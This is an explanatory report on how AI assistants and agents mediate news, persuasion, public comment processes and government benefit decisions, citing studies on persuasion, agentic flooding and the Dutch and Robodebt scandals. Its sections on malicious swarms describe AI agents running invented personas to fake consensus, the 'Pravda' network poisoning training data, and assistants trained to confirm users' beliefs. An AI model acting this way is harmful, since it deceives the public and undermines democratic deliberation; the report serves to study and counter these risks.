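A patient has no easy way to notice when an assistant's summary leaves out the argument of a patients' charity. If a search engine had listed the charity alongside a newspaper, the insurers' trade body and the regulator, the patient could have seen that all four existed, even after opening only one link.

*AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chatbots, which answer from what a model learned in training, from answer engines, which first look up current web pages and may cite them. Most of the evidence so far concerns these two, because agents that also carry out tasks are still at an early stage of deployment.

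Summaries are also hard to check in public. If a newspaper misdescribes the 30-day rule, its competitors can read the article and object, but an assistant's answer appears on one person's screen. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue that this makes slanted answers harder to detect and correct than slanted news. Research found that older media seldom converted people directly, but had more influence over which issues people thought about and what they saw as the problem. An assistant could present the rule as a matter of patients' rights or of rising premiums without stating anything false. If most people use a few similar models, most of them may get the same framing.

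A social network decides what people see only while they are using it. An agent that reads the web, email and messages for someone works across all of these services, so its provider could filter everything that person reads, just as it could filter the products they see. But agents could also weaken the platforms, because an agent that worked only for its user could collect posts from several networks and rank them by what the user wants to know. People would be better protected from a provider that abused its position if they could easily switch agents and at least some of the alternatives served their users well.

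### How many people get news from assistants

So far, few people rely on assistants for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that the share of people who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and that only 1% call them their main source. Among the youngest adults, the weekly share is 17%. The figures come from YouGov's survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the Reuters Institute (2026). The growth is uneven, and Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports no rise in the UK or the US.

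Only 4% of respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The chatbot figure is low partly because it includes people who never use chatbots for news. In the 27 markets where the survey asked this question, only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, so roughly two in five of those users say they always or often click through. People may overstate how often they do this.

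The survey covers standalone chatbots, so it leaves out people who only read the AI summaries above Google's search results. Google turns the summaries off for some breaking news but shows them for background questions like the patient's.

Most chatbot users also get news elsewhere, so they would probably notice if a chatbot's provider hid a major story. They would be less likely to notice a one-sided account of an insurance rule that few outlets covered. A third of people who get news from chatbots also ask them whether a news source is reliable, which gives providers some influence over which sources they trust.

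### Networks of invented people

The insurers may not control the patient's assistant, but they can publish far more than they could with human staff. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hostile fleet might do this. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

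A swarm of agents campaigning against the 30-day rule might invent 2,000 people. One could be a nurse who posts about her garden for three months before mentioning that rushed appeals lead to mistakes. Another could be a small employer who worries about premiums. The fake accounts would reply to one another, disagree about details and like each other's posts, and the agents would copy whichever posts got the most replies. The swarm would be harder to detect than older networks of fake accounts, which often posted near-identical messages.

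These 2,000 people would all express one deployer's opinion, but readers might take them for 2,000 separate opinions. Schroeder and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus" and argue that people adjust their views more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. They also warn that swarms could harass journalists or politicians until they withdraw from public life.

Much of this is still a projection. Deepfakes and invented news outlets appeared during the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the US, but neither requires a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at African countries, finds that the components of a swarm, including memory, planning and consistent personas, are emerging. However, nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use, and a large amount of AI-written political content does not prove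 that one exists.

Some floods of content may be aimed at software rather than people. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the network mainly targets the software that collects text for training language models. If they are right, propaganda publishers can influence AI assistants' answers without controlling the assistants.

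Russia's Internet Research Agency, which relied on human staff, had little measurable success on Twitter in 2016. About 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues point out that relying on people limited how quickly the agency could work and change its tactics. Agents would remove that limit, but they would still need to reach the other 99% of users.

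Platforms are best placed to stop swarms, since they can see how accounts behave together. But a real protest movement can also look coordinated, and fake accounts inflate the activity figures that help platforms sell advertising. Schroeder and colleagues therefore recommend compulsory monitoring with public audits. They expect this to make swarms riskier and more expensive to run, but not to stop all of them.

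### How persuasive AI is

A fleet can also talk to people individually. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a person or an AI system and did not say which. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

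The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. They beat every group of people on average:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | Chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
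| 19 professional canvassers | Got the issues a week ahead | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them how far each of their conversations had shifted someone's view and what the AI would have written instead. Their results improved by one point, which could easily be due to chance.

The AI normally replied within a second, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited the length of its replies and made it write at roughly the debaters' pace.

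The likely reason is that the faster AI could fit in more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people, as the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were also hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

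In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Their partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their views again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it is still useful evidence that one conversation rarely changes views for long. The researchers also offered people from the charity experiment a new bonus and found no remaining effect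 on donations.

### From one conversation to an election

A campaign's influence on an election depends on how many people it reaches and what its opponents do, as well as on how persuasive it is:

net influence = effect × share reached − what opponents undo.

If agents raise a candidate's support by three percentage points among the 5% of voters they reach, support in the whole electorate rises by 0.15 points. If the other side's agents reach 4% of voters with the same three-point effect, they cancel 0.12 points of that gain, leaving 0.03. This calculation assumes the effects are additive, which may not hold if both sides' agents talk to the same voters.

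If 5% of the population had such a conversation, the 12.9-point effect would average out to about 0.65 points across the population, and only about 0.1 points several months later. The effect is also on agreement with policies, and votes may be harder to change. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work, based on 59 randomised experiments, which found that political advertising had small effects regardless of the message, sender or audience.

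Agents also do little to help campaigns reach voters. A million 14-minute conversations would take about 233,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 130 people. A rich campaign could already hire that many people, but it would struggle to get a million voters to spend 14 minutes discussing policy. The participants in the experiments had agreed to take part and were paid.

When both sides have agents, a difference in reach can easily matter more than a difference in skill. If two campaigns each reach 5% of voters, and one has an effect of 3.3 points on those voters while the other has 3.0, the more persuasive campaign gains 0.015 points overall. If both have a 3-point effect but one reaches 20% of voters and the other 5%, the larger campaign gains 0.45 points, 30 times as much. A campaign without agents, or without the money and contacts to use them, may undo very little of its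 opponent's effect.

Cheap persuasion could also help a small patients' charity that could never afford canvassers. But the charity would depend on its AI provider. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could give one side of a contest an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to the models. Rules requiring providers to treat lawful campaigns alike would limit this power, as would competition between providers.

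### Twenty thousand emails about gas appliances

A campaign can influence policy without persuading the public if officials mistake its messages for public opinion. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 comments against the plan came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered software for political campaigns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Agency insiders said an agenda item usually gets only a handful. The board rejected the plan seven to five.

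The district's cybersecurity staff asked a small sample of the apparent senders whether they had written the messages. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about them, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints the newspaper's investigation. The district considered five replies too few for a firm conclusion.

The evidence doesn't fully support the headline "AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision". The volume of comments and the use of CiviClick are well established, but how the campaign used AI is not. CiviClick denies that it sent emails without consent or used AI to fabricate messages. Its chief executive said it had contacted more than half a million people. If each message came from a different person, about 4% of those contacted responded, which is plausible for a real campaign. However, three people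 denied sending the messages that carried their names, which suggests that at least some messages used people's names without their knowledge.

It is also unclear whether the messages changed the result. A federal prosecutor had threatened the board with legal action, and many residents worried about costs. Still, agency insiders believed the messages had influenced the decision, and one changed vote would have produced a tie. Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* quotes Matt Klink, the consultant behind the campaign, as saying that CiviClick made "the ultimate difference". But Klink said this in a sponsored interview and has an interest in looking effective.

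In March 2026 California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate an AI astroturf campaign (CleanTechnica, *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). A campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area has drawn similar complaints, and ten residents there disowned emails sent in their names through another platform, Speak4. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) links that campaign to a business group whose members include the oil company Chevron. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that regulators later recommended delaying the rules the campaign opposed.

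### Whether floods stop an agency from responding

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat public institutions as systems that process information. Citizens send in demands and evidence, officials use these to make decisions, and citizens learn the results and respond again. This works only if officials can tell what citizens want and citizens can understand and challenge what officials decide.

In this account, the time it took to write a comment used to protect the comment process. It kept the number of comments low enough for staff to read and suggested that the writer cared. Agents remove most of that effort, while many agencies must still accept and process every comment they receive. Each group then has a reason to send more comments to get noticed, even though this slows the process for everyone. The problem remains even if every comment is honest and comes from a real person, because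 a long, well-written comment no longer shows that its sender put in any work.

Floods of messages could weaken an agency's ability to respond by taking staff away from other work or making it harder to learn what the public wants. There is good evidence that floods take up staff time, although it predates this use of AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local election offices so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. Agents could produce such requests with much less effort.

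The South Coast case gives some support to the idea that floods of messages hide what the public wants. The district could not establish how many of the 20,000 messages came from people who meant to send them. It still held a meeting, which about 250 people joined, and reached a decision. The case does not show that the district became slower or stopped reading other comments.

The damage also depends on how officials use comments. If 20,000 messages repeat the same ten arguments, software can group them, so an agency that weighs the arguments loses little. An agency that counts supporters and opponents is much easier to mislead. Elected officials have a reason to count, since the senders may be voters.

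AI can help staff sort comments, but a strict filter will reject some comments from real citizens and a loose one will let floods of AI-written comments through. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear that agencies will respond with complicated forms or paid priority channels, which favour organisations with money and staff. This is a prediction, and they do not report a case in which AI-written comments have led an agency to add such barriers.

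One proposal is to change how people take part. On some platforms, people vote on short statements, and software looks for statements that opposing groups support. Agencies could also consult randomly selected citizens, which makes it harder for a campaign to invent participants because the agency chooses whom to ask. Both methods still need a way to check that participants are real people. Without one, whoever has the longest list of names may control what officials hear.

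### What deployers learn

If the insurers' agents talk to a million people about the 30-day rule, the insurers also learn which arguments work. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to compare versions of a message in millions of small tests and automatically spread the most effective ones. They also suggest that agents could infer from people's reactions how they intend to vote.

Useful tests of persuasion need a lot of data, however. The number of conversations needed for each version is about

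15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)².

If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a test needs about 6,300 conversations for each of two messages, or 12,600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a million conversations, the insurers could run about 80 such tests. A charity with 500 conversations could run one test, and it would probably miss any difference smaller than five points.

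Scale therefore gives large deployers an advantage, but a million tests of this kind would need more than 12 billion conversations. Clicks and replies are easier to collect than ratings, but they don't show whether anyone changed their mind, so a swarm that copies the posts with the most replies may mainly learn to start arguments.

Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the research, does not allow them to share the rest, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive model. A company could privately build a similar collection by running its own conversations and surveys. The coached debaters gained little from studying such transcripts, but a model can learn from far more of them than a person can read.

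Providers of personal assistants may learn the most about individuals, because people ask the assistants about their health, money and politics. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that assistants with long-term memory will increasingly confirm what their users already believe, since companies train them to give answers that people like. This might make users' views harder for anyone to change, including the provider. But a patient may also trust an assistant that has helped them for a year more than an insurer's agent. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only conversations between strangers, and they note that messages from people we know can be unusually effective.

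A provider, or a company that later bought it, could use this trust and knowledge to argue against the 30-day rule on an insurer's behalf. A law could forbid providers from using private conversations for paid persuasion, and people could choose assistants that store memories on the user's own device. Deleting the records sooner would give stronger protection, but the patient would have to explain the illness and unpaid bills to the assistant again.

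## Agents in public services

A patient too ill to return to work may have to claim a disability benefit. The patient can leave a bad insurer at the end of the year, but there is only one benefits office, and it has legal power over claimants even without agents. Agents can change who exercises that power and how many people one mistake affects.

### Where discretion goes

Officials who decide individual cases have discretion, meaning they can choose between outcomes the rules allow. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch officials once used it to award student grants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts and telephoned students to ask how they were doing. They also gave women less, on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that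 anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

Computers took over this work in stages. From the mid-1960s they stored records and printed decisions. By the early 1980s they proposed the decisions, and officials mostly pressed a button to accept them. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in such detail that staff only had to type in the forms. Later, students entered their own data, and an official looked at a case only if the student objected.

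Bovens and Zouridis argue that the discretion moved to the people who design the system. They have to choose a definition of income, turn a vague legal term into a yes-or-no question and decide which other databases to consult. Each choice affects every applicant to whom it applies. The designers of the grants system, for example, programmed the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected.

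Fixed rules protect people from an official's prejudices, but they also rule out sensible exceptions. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. The law no longer allowed such reductions once an automated system replaced this procedure.

Automated decisions can also depend on one another. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of 11 million annual tax returns. Other offices then used the income figure from the tax return to set means-tested benefits, so a mistake at the tax office could reduce someone's benefits. Such mistakes were hard to correct because some systems could not delete a withdrawn decision, only attach a note that it was wrong.

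### What an agent adds

Older systems work best with rules of the form "if X, then Y". An agent can also apply a rule that calls for judgement, such as whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment. It could read the claimant's letter, request a hospital record, compare the case with earlier ones, stop the payment and write to the claimant. With access to vehicle records, it could also find that a student has a car. Individual cases would again involve judgement, but an agent would exercise it instead of an official.

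The people who configure the agent choose its instructions, its tools and the point at which it must pass a case to an official. A one-sentence instruction to treat unexplained bank deposits as income unless the claimant proves otherwise could cost thousands of people money. The model's provider also has influence, because training that no legislature has reviewed partly determines which reasons the model treats as good.

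Mistakes can also build up over several steps. If an agent takes six steps on each claim and gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes about 94% of claims without a mistake (0.99⁶). Out of a million claims, about 58,500 would contain at least one mistake. This assumes that the mistakes are independent and that no later step corrects them. Many of the mistakes would be harmless.

Public bodies are not well organised to catch such mistakes. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) finds that they rely on separate compliance units and one-off approvals, while agents need continuous supervision. Brian Peltier, the chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration, similarly said in June 2026 that agencies have to keep testing agentic AI and sampling its work after launch because it can do unexpected things (reported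 by MeriTalk, a government technology publication).

### Plans and systems in use

Some government AI systems advise citizens or staff, some select cases for officials to examine, and some decide cases themselves. The plans for agents are mostly about deciding cases, but nearly all the newer AI systems in use advise people or select cases.

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2026 its government said it would move 50% of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Officials showed some early agents for public services at a government retreat, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. In August, more than 100 officials attended a workshop to start work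 on the strategic part of the project, ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports. The cabinet approved a full strategy in late November, and two days later the government named 17 technology partners, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap*. Mira, an assistant for government services, is due in March 2027. The government intends agents to make decisions, but none of these accounts describes an agent that already decides citizens' claims.

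It is also unclear what will count towards the 50%. Mohamed Roushdy, an executive at a finance company, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target is achievable if it includes services where AI only assists, especially simple ones with many users. He expected problems of trust and accountability to hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. A government could therefore reach 50% with agents that only assist staff, for example by drafting letters, or with agents that make decisions themselves, such as refusing visas.

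The government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the technology. This gives them a reason to count trivial uses towards the target and to avoid delaying adoption for testing. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, call the plan reckless in an opinion piece. They object that speed of adoption is a measure for vendors and that governments owe people a duty of care.

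Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that selects claims to review for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Staff make the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The department keeps some of the model's criteria secret so that fraudsters cannot get around them. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad.

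An older model at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) selects risky requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. In 2025 it was the department's only machine-learning model in live use at scale, and it was about three times as effective as a control group at finding high-risk requests, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the department put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after a review. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model has drawn criticism since its launch in 2021, including from the committee's chair, who wants departments to be open about such tools.

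Selection can also help people. Another DWP model flags child maintenance arrangements that may be about to break down, so that caseworkers can step in. The department estimates that this keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*. None of these models is an agent, because each performs a single step and leaves the rest to staff.

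The US Social Security Administration expects to use agents, but the tool Peltier described is a chatbot for its staff. Front-line employees use it every day for advice on the agency's policies and links to the relevant documents. America.gov, which the federal government launched on 29 September 2026, also only gives information so far. MeriTalk reports that passport renewals and other transactions will come next, followed by the ability to do work for users.

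The UK government announced an assistant for its GOV.UK website in January 2026, built with Anthropic using Claude models. The assistant would advise jobseekers on careers and training, and the government planned a limited rollout later that year, according to City AM's *Whitehall leans on AI to fix failing public services*.

### Two scandals that did not need agents

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, according to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh. The authority used a self-learning system that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros they did not owe, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

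The software was only part of the cause. It selected applications, which officials then investigated. The authorities also read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit over small mistakes in their paperwork. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that ministers, parliament and the courts had failed the families along with the tax authority.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler software. Between 2015 and 2019 it pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion. It took people's annual incomes from tax records and spread them evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, the scheme would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those without work, and so calculate a debt. To disprove it, the person had to find payslips that were often years old. A Royal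 Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt's main features could easily recur with agents, although neither scandal is evidence about how well agents decide, since Robodebt was little more than a faulty average. The government applied one wrong assumption to hundreds of thousands of people and left them to disprove it, and sending another demand cost almost nothing.

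An agent might have avoided the faulty average by asking employers for the missing payslips. It might also have pursued people more persistently, sending a new letter every week. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh warn that when an agent makes a decision in several steps, nobody may be able to trace the cause of a mistake. Agents can record every document they open and every message they send, which is more than most caseworkers do. But these records don't show why an agent acted as it did, and the model's explanation may be wrong.

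### An accurate system that mostly flags innocent people

An agent that seems accurate can still flag mostly people whose claims are correct. Suppose a benefits office has 1,000,000 claims, of which 2%, or 20,000, are wrong. An agent checks all of them and flags 90% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. It therefore flags 18,000 wrong claims and 49,000 of the 980,000 correct ones, so about 73% of the 67,000 people it flags made correct claims.

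In general, the share of flagged claims that really are wrong is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of all claims that are wrong, s is the share of wrong claims that the system flags and f is the share of correct claims that it flags. Finding more of the wrong claims hardly helps. Even if the agent caught all 20,000, 71% of the people it flagged would still be innocent. To get that share down to half, the office would have to cut f from 5% to about 1.8%.

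The harm depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the office keeps paying them while an official checks, most of the 49,000 only lose some time and worry about the result. If it stops their payments first, some will miss the rent. Even if officials clear 95% of the innocent people, the other 2,450 lose money they are entitled to, and that number grows if busy officials start to trust the flag.

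The British reviews find payment errors at a similar rate, only 21%, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab. The department reviews more than a million Universal Credit awards a year and gives claimants 14 days to supply evidence, as Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów* reports from the same researchers. That would mean roughly 790,000 reviews a year find no error. The 21% figure covers the whole programme, not the new model, which would help claimants if it picked cases more accurately. The department says the reviews have saved £1.7 billion.

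### Why one shared error is worse than many separate ones

Human caseworkers also make mistakes, and an agent may well make fewer. But for an appeals system, the distribution of mistakes matters as well as their number.

Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 20,000 claims over a year, for various reasons, and one claimant in ten appeals. A tribunal that can hear 100 appeals a week can handle the 40 or so that arrive. Now suppose a faulty instruction makes a fleet of agents wrongly refuse the same number of claims in a single week. The tribunal gets 2,000 appeals at once and needs 20 weeks to hear them, even if it does nothing else. The refusals also fall on people in similar circumstances, such as part-time workers with irregular hours, who may all turn to the same few advice centres.

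Shared errors are also harder to notice from inside the office. A supervisor may ask why two caseworkers treated similar claims differently, but agents with the same faulty instruction treat them all the same way. Internal review may not help if the reviewing agent misapplies the rule in the same way. It might miss all of the 20,000 wrong refusals, whereas an independent reviewer who catches 80% would miss 4,000.

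But a shared error is easier to correct once somebody finds it, because the office can fix the instruction and search its records for everyone affected, though even that can be slow. The DWP wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as having been overpaid carer's allowance, and flawed guidance, with no AI involved, led it to pursue some of them for debts. Finding everyone affected means reviewing 200,000 cases over about two years, according to Wired-Gov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*.

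### Dependence on a few suppliers

Few governments train their own leading models, so their agents usually depend on a company's model, cloud service or both. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among the first partners in the UAE's platform. With 17 partners, ministries should have some choice. The UAE also wants at least 90% of its agents to run inside secure government infrastructure, which helps protect data. But a ministry could still depend on a licence for one model, and could temporarily lose access to it, as foreign users of two Anthropic models did in June 2026.

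A model update could cause a less visible problem. If the new version applies "good reason" more narrowly than the old one, more claimants lose money although the law has not changed. An office could guard against this by testing each new version on several thousand past cases with known correct answers before it goes live.

That takes skilled staff. Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service, a federal technology office, said in November 2026 that agencies need enough technical capability of their own to oversee contractors. Anthropic's engineers are to work alongside civil servants so that the government can maintain the GOV.UK assistant in-house, but staff who can maintain software built around Claude may not be able to replace Claude.

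If tax offices, benefits offices and tribunals all used the same model, they could repeat one another's mistakes. An office that had replaced most of its caseworkers would have few people to take over during an outage, and few officials who could refuse an unlawful order.

### Agents that claim and appeal

Citizens can use agents too. Gleason spent months trying to recover local taxes that had been wrongly withheld from her pay in Washington, D.C. She then gave the task to an agent, which found that the city was waiting for a utility bill as proof of her address. It requested the bill, uploaded it and followed up by telephone. She did not yet know whether the refund would arrive. She is also a senior technology official, so she is not a typical user.

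Many people never get the help they are entitled to. UK claimants missed out on about £3.7 billion in 2024–25 because they did not report a change in their circumstances, such as a worsening disability. An agent could detect the change and report it. Researchers divide the effort of dealing with government into learning about a service, complying with its procedures and coping with the stress, and agents could reduce all three.

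Evidence that predates AI agents suggests that people use public services more when access is easier. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites research finding that an app for requesting municipal services in Boston led to a 33% increase in reports, and that online voter registration consistently increases enrolment. These studies measure use, so they don't show how many requests the authorities dealt with or whether the people most in need benefited.

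### The evidence for agentic flooding

An office that welcomes more claims may not have the staff to process them. Chris Schmitz, a doctoral student in Berlin, coined the term "agentic flooding" for this problem. He and his co-authors define it as an agent-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a government service.

In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes asking an agent whether his council tax band, which determines his local property tax, was fair. The agent found his band was higher than all his neighbours' and proposed next steps. Loosemore stopped it there, but he believes it would have collected the evidence, written an appeal and submitted it for about 12p. He argues that many services can cope only because confusing procedures make eligible people give up.

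Schmitz and colleagues looked for signs of flooding in 12 countries. They started with 2,288 services and kept a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to reduce the effort of applying, evidence that demand had changed, and a government body or reputable source that attributed the change to AI. This left 84 cases in 11 countries, and officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of them. For instance, some German social courts attribute much of a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

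Calling this use "agentic" overstates what most of these people did. In 87% of the cases, the main mechanism was cheap text from a language model, and people handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues count ordinary chatbots as agents if they can use tools such as web search. They found no clear sign yet of agents that navigate government websites on their own.

The dataset is also weak evidence about how much AI has increased demand. Only 25 of the 84 cases include figures on volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Officials may blame AI for a rise that has other causes, or miss AI's role when people submit short standard forms. A language model did much of the searching, although a person checked every case. Schmitz and colleagues accept these limits and make no claim about how common flooding is or how much of it AI causes.

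Loosemore's statistics have the same problem. He points out that benefit appeals to the DWP have risen by more than 60% since the first AI tools for benefits appeared in 2022. But the number of appeals also depends on how many people claim benefits and how many claims the department refuses.

In their paper, the researchers describe the effects so far as moderate and think an acute collapse of services is unlikely, mainly because governments can always make applying harder. They see the greatest risk in services that offer a lot of money and have relied on complicated procedures to limit demand, such as courts and tax offices. Some of the coverage is more alarming, including Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*, which says they warned that public authorities will soon run out of capacity unless they act quickly.

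### Who loses from new barriers

Governments can introduce fees, compulsory appointments or limits on applications much faster than they can hire staff or redesign a service. Officials responded to the surge with such barriers in 14 of the 84 cases. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. In 21 cases, officials introduced AI tools of their own, usually for a single step such as sorting comments.

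These barriers are hardest for people who have little money or struggle with computers, including those who never used AI. Suppose an office charges £30 for an appeal that has a 40% chance of restoring £200. The appeal is worth £80 on average, more than the fee, but a claimant with £20 left until the end of the month can't pay it. In many places the law forbids fees for welfare applications. Offices there could require in-person appointments instead, but these are difficult for anyone who is ill or lives far away.

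A limit on applications per person would do less harm, since most people file only a few. It requires reliable identity checks, and it wouldn't prevent 4,000-page letters. Shorter, structured forms would help with those. The Netherlands tried a narrower remedy for objections to property valuations. It stopped companies that file objections for owners from collecting fees in certain types of case.

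Even an office that could process every claim might not have the money to pay them all. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. If agents helped the remaining eligible people to claim, the government would have to spend more or reduce what each person gets.

TNO Vector's *When AI floods government services* suggests that some services could avoid most of the paperwork by paying people without requiring a claim. Dutch child benefit comes close to this. When parents register a birth, the benefits office receives the data and prepares the application, which the parents usually only have to check. The payment then rises automatically when they have another child. This works because the office already has the facts it needs. A disability claim is harder to prepare in advance because no public register records how far a patient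 can walk.

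## Why the people affected have little say

If an agent refuses a patient's disability claim, the patient cannot take the claim to another benefits office. The patient can only try to get the decision changed, which is difficult without knowing why the agent refused the claim or even that an agent was involved. Other people can switch to a different supplier but have no way to object, and some can do neither.

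### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation treats them badly. Exit means leaving, for example by changing insurer. Voice means trying to make the organisation change, by complaining, protesting or voting. A complaint is more effective if the person can threaten to leave. But when leaving is easy, the customers who care most about quality tend to go first, and those who stay lose their most effective complainers. Hirschman pointed out that some organisations are glad to see them go. An insurer, for example, would save money if the patients who appeal every refusal went elsewhere.

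People affected by agents differ a lot in how much exit and voice they have:

| Affected party | Exit | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with a private insurer | Change insurer, if another will cover the illness | Appeal, or complain to a regulator |
| Benefits claimant | Give up the benefit | Appeal, go to a tribunal, vote |
| Job applicant whom an agent rejects | Apply elsewhere, perhaps to employers with the same software | Often nothing short of a lawsuit |
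| Writer of an email that an agent blocks | Telephone instead | None without learning of the block |
| Driver who pays a price set by software | Drive to a cheaper station, if there is one | Little, because the pricing is usually legal |

People who are not customers of the deployer often have the least say. An insurer loses premiums when a patient leaves, but an employer may never learn that its agent rejected a good applicant, and the applicant cannot pressure the employer by taking their business elsewhere.

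Switching providers also helps less if every alternative uses similar agents. Almost all of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a patient who changes insurer may have the next claim decided by the same model. The new insurer could still give the model more generous instructions.

### Five steps to a remedy

To contest an agent's action successfully, a person must know that an agent acted, identify its deployer, learn the reason, reach someone with the authority to change the outcome, and obtain a remedy. Failing at any step ends the attempt. If half of the people who reach each step complete it, only about 3% get a remedy (0.5⁵). A law that guaranteed everyone a reason would raise this only to about 6%, because most people would still fail at one of the other four steps. If 90% completed each step, about 59% would get a remedy.

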